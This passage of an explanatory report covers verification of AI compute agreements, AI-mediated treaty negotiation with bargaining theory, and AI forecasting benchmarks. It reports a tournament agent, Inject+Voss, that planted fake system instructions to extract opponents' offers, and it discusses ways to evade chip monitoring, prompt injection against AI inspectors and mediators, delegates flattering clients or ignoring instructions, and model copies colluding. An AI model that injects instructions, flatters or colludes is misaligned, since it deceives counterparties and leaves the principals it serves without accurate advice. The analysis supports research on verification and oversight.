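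B doesn't have to repeat much. If a fraction *p* of A's records is false and B checks *n* of them at random, the probability that B finds at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, B has a 95 percent chance of catching A if 1 percent of the records are false. If only 0.1 percent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data center, so B needs about as many checks for a large one as for a small one.

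To deter A from cheating in the original game between two rivals, B had to detect more than a third of A's cheating in time. If A falsified 1 percent of its records, checking 41 of them would be enough. If racing alone were worth 10 to A, B would need to check about 150. This is encouraging, but it assumes that cheating leaves false records, and A will look for ways to cheat without leaving any.

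For example, A could train a model on chips that are supposedly idle and keep the result in their memory until the inspectors leave. Memory wipes defend against this. B sends a random starting number, and A's machines use it to compute enough values to fill all their memory at once. B then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. That is enough time to look up a stored value, but not to recompute one that was left out to make room for other data.

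Amodo's *Memory Wipes* gives figures for this. In its calculation for ordinary memory, a cheating processor could perform about 40,900 steps before time ran out, but recomputing a value takes at least 65,536. The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of memory, along with an attached disk. From speeds measured on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, they then estimated 43 minutes for one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, if the disks are left out. With disks it could take more than 24 hours. The disk they tested advertised 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 when they filled it completely. (These are corrected numbers, because Amodo's first version of the analysis left out part of the security requirement.)

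A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 3 percent of a machine's time, which seems tolerable, so it may be best to keep disks out of the monitored racks altogether. Amodo expects less than a gigabyte to remain unwiped on each tray, about a thousandth of the space needed for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Someone could in principle hide such a model across a thousand trays, though the operating system and drivers take up much of the unwiped space. Amodo still has to work out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

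Power monitoring is another way to catch work on supposedly idle chips. Busy chips use more electricity, so B can estimate how much computing took place and compare that with A's records. If the records account for 60 percent of the chips' capacity and B estimates 90 percent from power use, A would need to explain the other 30 percent. It is harder to tell training from inference by power use alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that this would work against a state trying to disguise its activities, unless A temporarily gives B access to its code so that B can learn how each kind of work affects power use.

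They are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of, say, 128 chips. Answering text requests needs little capacity, whereas groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. An update to a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send over a link that carries 10 megabytes per second. The same link could carry more than a million words of text every second. But if A could compress the update a hundredfold, sending it would take only 17 minutes. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

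All these methods apply only to chips B knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart would look for these by tracking chips from the factory, since few companies can make them, instead of searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find some of the chips that this tracking misses.

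A harder problem is that a rule that allows inference but not training may be the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, an important method for improving models, a model attempts many tasks and developers then adjust it according to the results. The attempts are inference, so A could run them openly on its monitored chips and adjust the model on a much smaller number of hidden ones. To prevent this, an agreement would also need rules about what inference may be used for.

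### When an AI system reads the evidence

Checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, but it takes judgment to decide whether a million conversations are really practice material for a new model or part of a hacking campaign. Cankaya's design therefore allows AI inspectors inside the sealed environment, which is where AI auditing and compute verification overlap. He cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an inspector built on Anthropic's Claude used measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was.

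Forgery is a smaller problem for this inspector than for Forethought's auditor. The tap's hashes committed A to its records before A knew which ones B would ask for, and recomputation shows whether the declared model produced them. A can still put misleading text into its records, so prompt injection remains a threat. However, if A has to keep its records, B can ask to have old ones examined again when better inspectors become available, so a cheat would also have to fool future inspectors.

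Compute verification could help AI auditors in return, because the sealed environment addresses the question of whose computer the auditor should run on. If two states ever accept such an environment for checking data centers, they could also use it to verify agreements unrelated to AI, such as fishing quotas.

Neither use is safe if the room leaks, and the two sides need very different levels of protection. Cankaya thinks engineers can keep secret communication with A's chips below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, copying out a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, so A couldn't do much hidden work that way. But B's computers in the sealed room handle A's secrets, and a few bits of the right secret could be valuable, so the room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data center. That is more practical for the room because it might hold as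 few as three racks.

### What the pilots have tested

Two companies are trying to build working systems from these ideas. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. It uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's output when the repeated computation doesn't exactly match the original. Amodo also has projects on hashing, power analysis and tap design. The memory-wipe figures are useful, but they concern only one component, and most of the GB200 numbers are estimates.

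The other company is Lucid Computing, a startup that describes its plans in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The system should support claims about where the chips are, what they are doing, and which model they have loaded. A small processor starts before the rest of the server and checks the server's basic software, while other devices measure power use and network traffic. Another component compares these results with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt.

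Lucid's design relies partly on confidential computing, which Cankaya wants to avoid depending on, so the two approaches suit somewhat different users. A regulator checking a company may be happy to trust Nvidia's security features, but China would have reason to worry that an American chip company could help an American data center operator cheat. Lucid combines several kinds of evidence so that a single broken component doesn't defeat the whole system. It also plans to build prototypes for recomputation.

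The most valuable part of Lucid's project may be the red team, a group that tries to break the system. The host institute controls the tests and doesn't show Lucid the plan in advance. The red team will try, among other things, to replace the servers' basic software, fake the power readings, route data through hidden connections and tamper with the hardware. Lucid has promised that the results will be public even if they are bad. So far it has announced targets, such as estimating computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 percent, and has given itself 18 months.

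An error of 10 percent could conceal the work of one or two chips out of 16, but in a data center with 100,000 chips it could conceal the work of 10,000, unless other evidence exposed them. Lucid acknowledges that its pilot isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, mainly because there are so many devices and it is hard to make sure each one is properly installed.

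Lucid reports Amodo's grades for progress across the field. The underlying algorithms have advanced a lot. Work on securing the recomputation servers, installing taps reliably and protecting the sites is not on track, and red-teaming of recomputation has not started. So the sampling formula is sound, but nobody has yet shown that a real installation would give B honest samples under attack by a skilled opponent.

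The field is also tiny. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that it had fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers worldwide, and that total spending on research aimed at international agreements had been below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and is asking the British government to invest, so he has an interest in making the field look neglected, but his estimates would have to be far too low for the field to be large. Demand may be growing, since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

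Some next steps are cheap. Milton suggests that the AI Security Institute try to disguise training as inference in Amodo's pilot. Lucid Computing offers researchers free access to a site in a Californian data center if they commit to publishing their findings, although its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* page doesn't guarantee them any AI chips.

### How soon verification could work

The most thorough estimate comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify rules about AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary compares what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of such effort:

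| Type of agreement | Immediately | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

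Harack and colleagues made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. If any of these is wrong, verification gets easier.

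The estimate is optimistic in assuming a serious effort. Five years from July 2025 would be the middle of 2030, but a year later the field has 15 engineers and that effort has hardly started. Harack wrote in April 2026 that a full system would still take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, so the expected completion date had become later as time passed.

One scheme in the Oxford report uses simple verification hardware in each data center, plus a separate data center that both sides have inspected, where they can run private checks. Cankaya prefers a sealed room at every site, so that secrets never have to leave it, but he admits that having more of these rooms creates more places where secrets could leak. The choice affects the timetable, because a shared facility needs a location that both sides accept, while the sealed rooms need many more guards.

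Scher and Thiergart also found that most methods need years of research before anyone can use them. Their analysis assumes strong political support and cheating by well-resourced states. Yet they think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because more access can make up for missing technology. If a state can't get trustworthy measurements from another state's chip, it can send somebody to look at the chip. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 summary of their work, says inspectors could almost immediately start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras.

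These estimates are compatible because they describe different bargains. A government could accept intrusive inspections soon, or wait several years for equipment that reveals less. MIRI thinks that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has good reason to prefer inspections now. A government more worried about foreign spies will want to wait. In either case, a trade-off between transparency and security is hard to avoid.

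Better AI would remove only some of the obstacles:

| Part of the system | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Permission to inspect |
| Network taps | Engineering, production and secure installation |
| Recomputation | A sealed environment that both sides trust |
| Power monitoring | Accuracy, and tests against deliberate disguise |
| Memory wipes | Slow disks and unwiped memory |
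| Finding undeclared chips | Control of the supply chain, and intelligence |
| AI auditors and inspectors | AI that resists deception and rarely gives false alarms |

Only the last row depends mainly on progress in AI, and even there the auditor needs trustworthy hardware. Scher and Thiergart say that these AI-enabled checks would be very useful but need the technology to develop favorably. Cankaya asks whether inspectors will benefit from the same advances that make the monitored models more capable. If they do, AI progress helps both sides, and B can't assume that its inspector will stay ahead.

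AI could also speed up some of the engineering, for instance by finding flaws in a tap's design, but it can't give B permission to put the tap in A's building. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with possible equivalents for AI. She rated a compulsory inventory of data center hardware as having low feasibility at present. The obstacle is that no central body exists that could make anyone hand over the list.

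A and B would also have to agree on what happens when a check fails. A recomputed answer might not match because A cheated, or because of a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. B can't excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, because A could then cheat and blame the equipment. But false alarms would soon destroy the agreement if B treated every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system together until they know its typical errors, and to agree in advance how much more A must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

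States can start some of this work before they have a treaty. Milton notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. He proposes similar trials in British data centers. A government that inspects itself will at least learn what it would be asking of a rival and which of its own secrets an inspector would probably find.

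## Tools for negotiation and mediation

An agreement has to be negotiated before inspectors can check compliance with it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a design that combines AI delegates like those Vaintrob imagined with a neutral AI mediator. Each party confides in its own delegate, and the delegates negotiate through the mediator, which looks for terms both sides would accept.

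### From private wishes to a proposal

Suppose states A and B are discussing two measures. Inspectors would visit B's data centers every month, and A would let B buy advanced chips.

A's delegate starts by reading A's policy papers, then asks officials about whatever the papers leave unclear (preference elicitation). It might ask them to choose, for example between selling the chips in return for monthly inspections and doing neither. B's delegate does the same with B's officials. These invented scores show what the delegates might learn, with no agreement counting as zero:

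| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly inspections of B's data centers | +4 | −2 |
| Chip sales to B | −3 | +5 |
| Both measures | +1 | +3 |

B would refuse the inspections without the chip sale, and A would refuse the chip sale without the inspections, but both gain if they do both. The mediator receives the scores in confidence and searches for packages like this one. Anyone could find it when there are only two measures, but 20 yes-or-no measures make more than a million possible packages. A computer can easily search through all of them, which a team of diplomats could not do by hand. A language model could also suggest measures that nobody has listed, such as inspecting only the largest sites.

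The mediator then sends a package to both delegates without revealing either side's scores to the other. If the package touches something important and a delegate isn't sure what its government wants, it asks the officials. Otherwise it brings them the package, explains the compromises and how hard it would be to get more, and lets them decide. The mediator could announce an acceptance only if both governments accept, so that neither looks eager when the other refuses.

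Forethought would train a delegate to get good results for its client, and a mediator to find fair deals while giving the parties as little reason as possible to mislead the mediator. A trusted third party could run the mediator, but in high-stakes talks the parties might insist on cryptographic security and open code instead.

### Facilitating a group decision

Groups can often make decisions together without delegates. In Forethought's simpler design, an AI facilitator briefly interviews each member of a group of 3 to 300 people in private and works out where they agree and disagree. It then proposes a statement or a next step and revises it in response to complaints. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with existing models.

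The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. It uses one language model to draft statements that might express a group's shared view and another to predict how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in a large British study, more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This lead is modest, but the statements also incorporated dissenting views instead of just reflecting the majority view.

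The machine doesn't give participants any information about the issue, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that a system designed to maximize consensus may work against real deliberation, in which people should be free to go on disagreeing. A follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), partly answers this by broadening what counts as common ground. A statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another can be a good result because a later vote or negotiation can build on it, and diplomats might find it more useful than a consensus.

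An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion continues. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this limit by giving people AI representatives that deliberate for them, which makes facilitation similar to the delegate design again.

None of this shows that a mediator would work between rival states. Participants in the British study had little to gain by misstating their opinions, but a government may gain a lot by doing so.

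### Why the parties have a reason to lie

If A claims that selling the chips would cost it 5 instead of 3, the package seems to leave A worse off by 1, so the mediator has to find A something extra. B can do the same by claiming that inspections would cost it 5 instead of 2. If both exaggerate, the package seems to be worth −1 to A and nothing to B, and the mediator concludes that there is no deal, even though the package is actually worth 4 to the two of them together.

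The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mediator can fully solve this problem. They considered a seller with a single object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. Both report their values to a broker, who decides whether the object changes hands and at what price. Ideally, the broker's rules would meet four conditions:

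- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside has to put in money.

Under the theorem, no rules can meet all four if the two ranges of possible values overlap and neither range has gaps. The theorem also assumes that the two values are statistically independent, and that both sides are risk-neutral and value an extra dollar equally whatever happens.

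Haggling without a broker doesn't help. Take any bargaining procedure, along with the strategies that clever parties would use in it. A broker could ask both sides for their true values and then play those strategies for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie to the broker, since a lie would only make the broker play a worse strategy on its behalf. So if no honest broker can reach the ideal, no other procedure can. (This imaginary broker is rather like a pair of AI delegates.)

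In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more than the seller does in half of all cases, by an average of 1/3, so full efficiency would yield expected gains of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Now suppose the mediator approves a sale whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at a price halfway between the two reports. If the seller is honest, a buyer whose true value is 0.8 can expect to gain 0.8*r* − 0.75*r*² by reporting *r*. An honest report of 0.8 yields 0.16, but a report of 0.53 yields 0.21. The buyer loses some deals by lying but pays less in the others. The seller has the same reason to overstate their value.

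When each side allows for the other's lies, they can settle into a stable pattern where the buyer reports two thirds of its value plus 1/12, and the seller reports two thirds of its value plus 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 then offers about 0.48, and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.50. They trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's, which happens with probability 9/32. The average gain from a trade is 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the 1/6 they could expect if both reported honestly.

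Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better in this example. The procedure loses 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 16 percent of the possible value.

A mediator with outside funding could remove the incentive to lie. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither side's report affects its own price. But the mediator would have to cover the difference, which averages 1/6, as much as the average total gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

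Simple sealed offers already achieve the 84 percent, so better AI can't raise it. Real negotiations may fall well below that level, though, when people run out of time, misunderstand each other or never think of the best package, and AI could recover much of this loss. It could also help the parties settle on a good pattern of offers. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, mentions that the sealed-offer game has other stable patterns, some of which yield no gains. Two delegates could agree in advance to use the best one.

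### Ways around the theorem

The parties can do better than that only if one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold. This is easiest when they already know a price that suits them both, because they can use it. They could also make private information checkable. For example, an AI auditor might confirm from A's records what chip sales would cost A, so that A could no longer exaggerate the cost. However, an auditor couldn't learn from a government's budget how much it fears losing a race.

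The most promising way for AI tools to help is to bring more issues into the negotiation. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) studies talks in which both sides know how much the best package is worth in total, but not which package it is. It finds that the parties can reach a fully efficient deal if they can make offers on whole packages, but that some of the value is always lost if they settle each item separately.

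Suppose A and B know that the best package is worth 30 to them together. A can offer B every package, each with a side payment that leaves A with exactly 20. B keeps whatever is left, so B picks the package with the largest total, and A never has to reveal its scores. An AI delegate could easily work out the payments for thousands of packages, which would be tedious for people.

People can find worthwhile trades on a small scale. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people in a laboratory bargain over three items, about half of which were worth trading. Some could make offers on bundles and others only on single items. When bargainers knew the total gain but not which items produced it, those who could bundle did nearly as well as bargainers who knew everything, while those limited to single items did about as badly as bargainers who knew nothing.

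More information also made talks more likely to fail when the known total was large, as people held out for better terms or argued about what was fair. The participants tended to start with single items. Bochet and colleagues think negotiators should avoid this, because settling the easy points early leaves less to trade later. AI delegates could be built to start with packages of items and not to hold out, if their clients let them.

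For an AI treaty, the weakest part of this reply is its assumption that the parties know the total value of a deal. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous a race is will also disagree about how much stopping it is worth, so they may need shared epistemics tools before they can bargain this way. However, Jackson and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the parties know the total only roughly or not at all.

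Repeated dealings can also help, because a party that gains nothing this year may expect to gain later. *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (Skrzypacz and Toikka, 2015) shows exactly when repetition makes full efficiency possible. Each side's lowest possible expectation of the total gains from the relationship, given what it knows at the start, is added to the other's, and the sum must be at least as large as the gains an outsider would expect.

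In the uniform example, suppose the buyer and seller meet every year indefinitely, and each keeps last year's value with probability *γ* and otherwise draws a new one. The condition then requires both sides to value next year's gains at at least 1/(2 − *γ*) of this year's. That is 50 percent if values are new every year and 91 percent if they change only one year in ten. If values never change, repetition doesn't help. A government's attitude to AI probably changes slowly, so this reply is weaker for treaties than for routine trade. AI delegates that bargain every day wouldn't necessarily help, since values change less from one day to the next.

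Another approach limits what the parties know about their own interests. Schottmüller supposes that the buyer learns only whether its value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether its value is below 2/3. They trade at a price of 1/2 if both answers are yes. Since neither can fine-tune a lie, the gains rise:

| Arrangement in the uniform example | Expected gains | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
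| Best procedure when both know their values | 0.141 | 84% |
| Each side learns one of two signals | 0.148 | 89% |
| Each side learns one of four signals | 0.163 | 97.5% |
| Full efficiency | 0.167 | 100% |

A mediator who releases information gradually can close the gap completely. In *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024), the mediator fixes a price of 0.5 and visits both sides repeatedly. Each visit rules out the highest and lowest remaining values. As soon as one side learns its exact value, it stops the process and decides whether to trade. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer learns its value first and buys. The seller knows only that its own value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so it has no reason to object.

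An AI mediator might suit this role if it also produced the analysis both governments used to learn what a deal was worth to them. But the method depends on the parties knowing little about that value at the start, and governments have their own analysts. It can also leave one party regretting the deal. For example, if an item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.55 to the seller, they trade at 0.5, and the seller later discovers that it lost 0.05. A state that discovered such a loss might pull out of a treaty.

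The theorem also assumes sophisticated bargainers. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) instead models people who think only a few steps ahead. If the mediator can tell how many steps each person thinks ahead, most of the original analysis still holds. Otherwise, the only rules that keep people honest are ones that pick a price at random and let them take it or leave it. Assuming less sophisticated bargainers therefore does little to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and capable AI delegates would probably make the parties more sophisticated anyway.

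The assumption that an extra dollar's value to each side never changes may matter more. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) shows that when this assumption doesn't hold, efficient trade is often possible, provided that private information doesn't affect either side's preferences too strongly.

### Tests of AI negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI delegates so far, held online in February 2025. Participants wrote instructions for an AI agent, which then negotiated against the other participants' agents. They could practice on the sale of a used lamp before the tournament, in which the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first version of the paper covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the published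 version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

Agents instructed to be friendly and empathetic reached more deals and did better overall. Domineering agents won more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides combined. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an entry whose author had instructed it to be ruthless. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other is rude.

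These results are correlations, and people who write warm instructions may also write better ones. The warmth ratings came from another AI model.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value and the 93rd for the value it won for itself.

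Inject+Voss, the agent that won the most for itself, cheated by sending its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promising that it wouldn't see the answer. Many opponents complied, but afterwards they rated the experience so poorly that Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 4 percent on that measure, which kept it from winning the overall title.

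Tests with human clients are smaller. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help available in each game. An advisor recommended moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate bargained for the player. People liked the advisor best, but groups gained the most when delegates were available. If officials also prefer advisors, ministries may choose tools that produce smaller gains.

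Language models don't clearly bargain better than people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models achieved similar total gains in the same games. Agents built for the task that used statistics instead of language gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive offers.

Companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. No foreign ministry seems to have published a trial of AI delegates or an AI mediator in real talks, and Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business. Treaties are also harder to negotiate than simple sales because they can involve secret programs, divided governments and partners who may cheat later.

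### Problems nobody has solved

Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. A good delegate needs to know its government's real bottom line, which makes it an excellent target for spies. In the uniform example, a buyer who knew the seller's true value could offer slightly more than that and refuse to go higher. The buyer's expected gain would rise from about 0.07 to 0.17, and the seller's would fall to nothing. The trade would be fully efficient, so an efficient negotiation can still leave a government with no gain if its secrets have leaked.

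A delegate may also flatter its client. Language models tend to tell people what they want to hear, and Forethought considers making them serve a client's real interests an unsolved problem. A delegate might assure a minister that an unrealistic demand is reasonable, or present a poor deal as a triumph. The minister would struggle to detect this, because nobody sees the deals that a better delegate would have found. Delegates sometimes ignore plain instructions too. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. A government can protect itself by keeping the final decision, but that helps less if its officials rely on the delegate to explain the terms.

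The mediator can be manipulated in several ways. A party can lie to it, as the theorem predicts, or plant instructions in the documents it reads. Its operator may also favor one side. The economist Yamaguchi points out that many real intermediaries share interests with one of the parties and may steer the talks in that party's favor. Even an honest mediator has to weigh several parties' wishes at once. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, a study of how AI could help professional mediators, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) expect this to get harder as the parties' values change and some parties act in bad faith.

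If all sides use the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI delegates each have a 10 percent chance of missing a loophole in a draft treaty. Both would miss it 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but the figure could be close to 10 percent if they are copies of one model, and a mediator running on that model may miss it too. A trick that works on one copy would also work on the others, as Inject+Voss showed, and copies might find it easier to collude against their clients. States will probably want their own models for security, which would make the delegates' errors less alike, but the mediator still has to run on a model that both sides accept.

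## Tools for forecasting and agreeing on facts

Good negotiators can still fail to find a deal if their governments disagree about what would happen without one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that because war costs both sides something, there is, under very broad conditions, a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He then asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it.

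Fearon found two convincing reasons why states go to war when both would prefer a deal. Leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and they may misrepresent it to get better terms. The two sides may also find terms that suit both but have no way to commit to keeping them. Fearon considered a third reason, disputes over things that can't be divided, but found it less convincing because states can usually add side payments. Verification tools help with commitment, and shared epistemics tools are for cases where the two sides have different beliefs about their prospects.

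### Two states that both expect to win

Suppose that states A and B could race for leadership in AI, which is worth 100 to the winner, and that each would use up 10 by racing. A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a race and won't accept less in a deal. B puts its own chance at 60 percent, so it wants at least 50. Together they want at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide. At least one state must be too optimistic, since their estimates add up to 130 percent, but each can think the other is the one that is wrong.

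The two sides don't have to agree completely on their chances of winning. Racing would leave them 20 worse off in total, so some split will satisfy both as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to 120 percent or less. If both put A's chance at 60 percent, any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than a race.

Agreeing about the danger can also be enough for a deal. If both governments believe that a race has a 10 percent chance of destroying the prize, A expects 0.9 × 70 − 10 = 53 and B expects 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44. These add up to 97, so a deal is possible even though they still disagree about who would win. Forecasts of the danger may also be easier to accept than forecasts of the winner, because they don't imply that either government is behind.

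Fearon argued that rational states can disagree about their relative power only if one of them has private information. A tool that reads public sources can do little to reveal that information, but it can help with a more ordinary problem that he deliberately set aside, which is that governments misread public evidence.

### AI forecasting

In February, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) described a forecasting tool that people could use like a search engine. An official in A's government might ask whether B will catch up. The tool would turn this into questions with checkable answers, such as whether a developer in B will match A's best model on a certain test by the end of 2027. For each question, it would look up how often similar events have happened, search for recent news and estimate a probability. It would also explain how the precise question might differ from what the official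 wanted to know. For example, B could match A on the test and still be far behind in secret military systems.

Several companies have built similar forecasting systems. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information, and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before the system produces a final estimate.

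Researchers usually compare such systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that someone who always says 50 percent scores 50, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and by October the best specialized AI system had reached 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning score a little over 61, so all of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

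In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected this for November.

The human scores date from 2024, though, and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The criticism is fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

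The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to a team of AI systems and to a team of ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. It also hides the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems. A score of zero would be a tie:

| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
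| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap between the teams is much too small to show which is better, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring. So the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting general questions about the near future.

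Questions about an AI treaty are harder in several ways. One is that no market sets a price for the chance that B is hiding a training run, so a system that mostly follows market prices would have nothing to follow. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price.

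Governments also want answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they signed an agreement. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of this kind. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems have probably improved but are still worse than top superforecasters.

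Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. If states sign treaties only when they see a disaster coming, disasters might often follow treaties even if the treaties make them less likely. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

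The most awkward weakness is in forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise proves little, but Todd (2026) looked at 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. If A and B both relied on a typical superforecaster, they might agree and still start negotiating too late.

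### Exploring scenarios

Forethought's second design, for scenario planning, is meant to show a government what a single probability can't, such as how a treaty could go wrong. It starts with a description of a situation and a proposed action. The system identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions step by step, while a "game master" model estimates the effects. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments changed the result.

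A and B could use this to explore what might happen if inspectors found a suspicious data center in the treaty's second year. Suppose the treaty collapses in 120 of 400 runs. The real probability could still differ from 30 percent, because the game master may simulate governments' behavior inaccurately. Running the simulation 40,000 times would reduce the random error from about 4.5 percentage points to 0.45, but any inaccuracies in the game master would affect those runs too.

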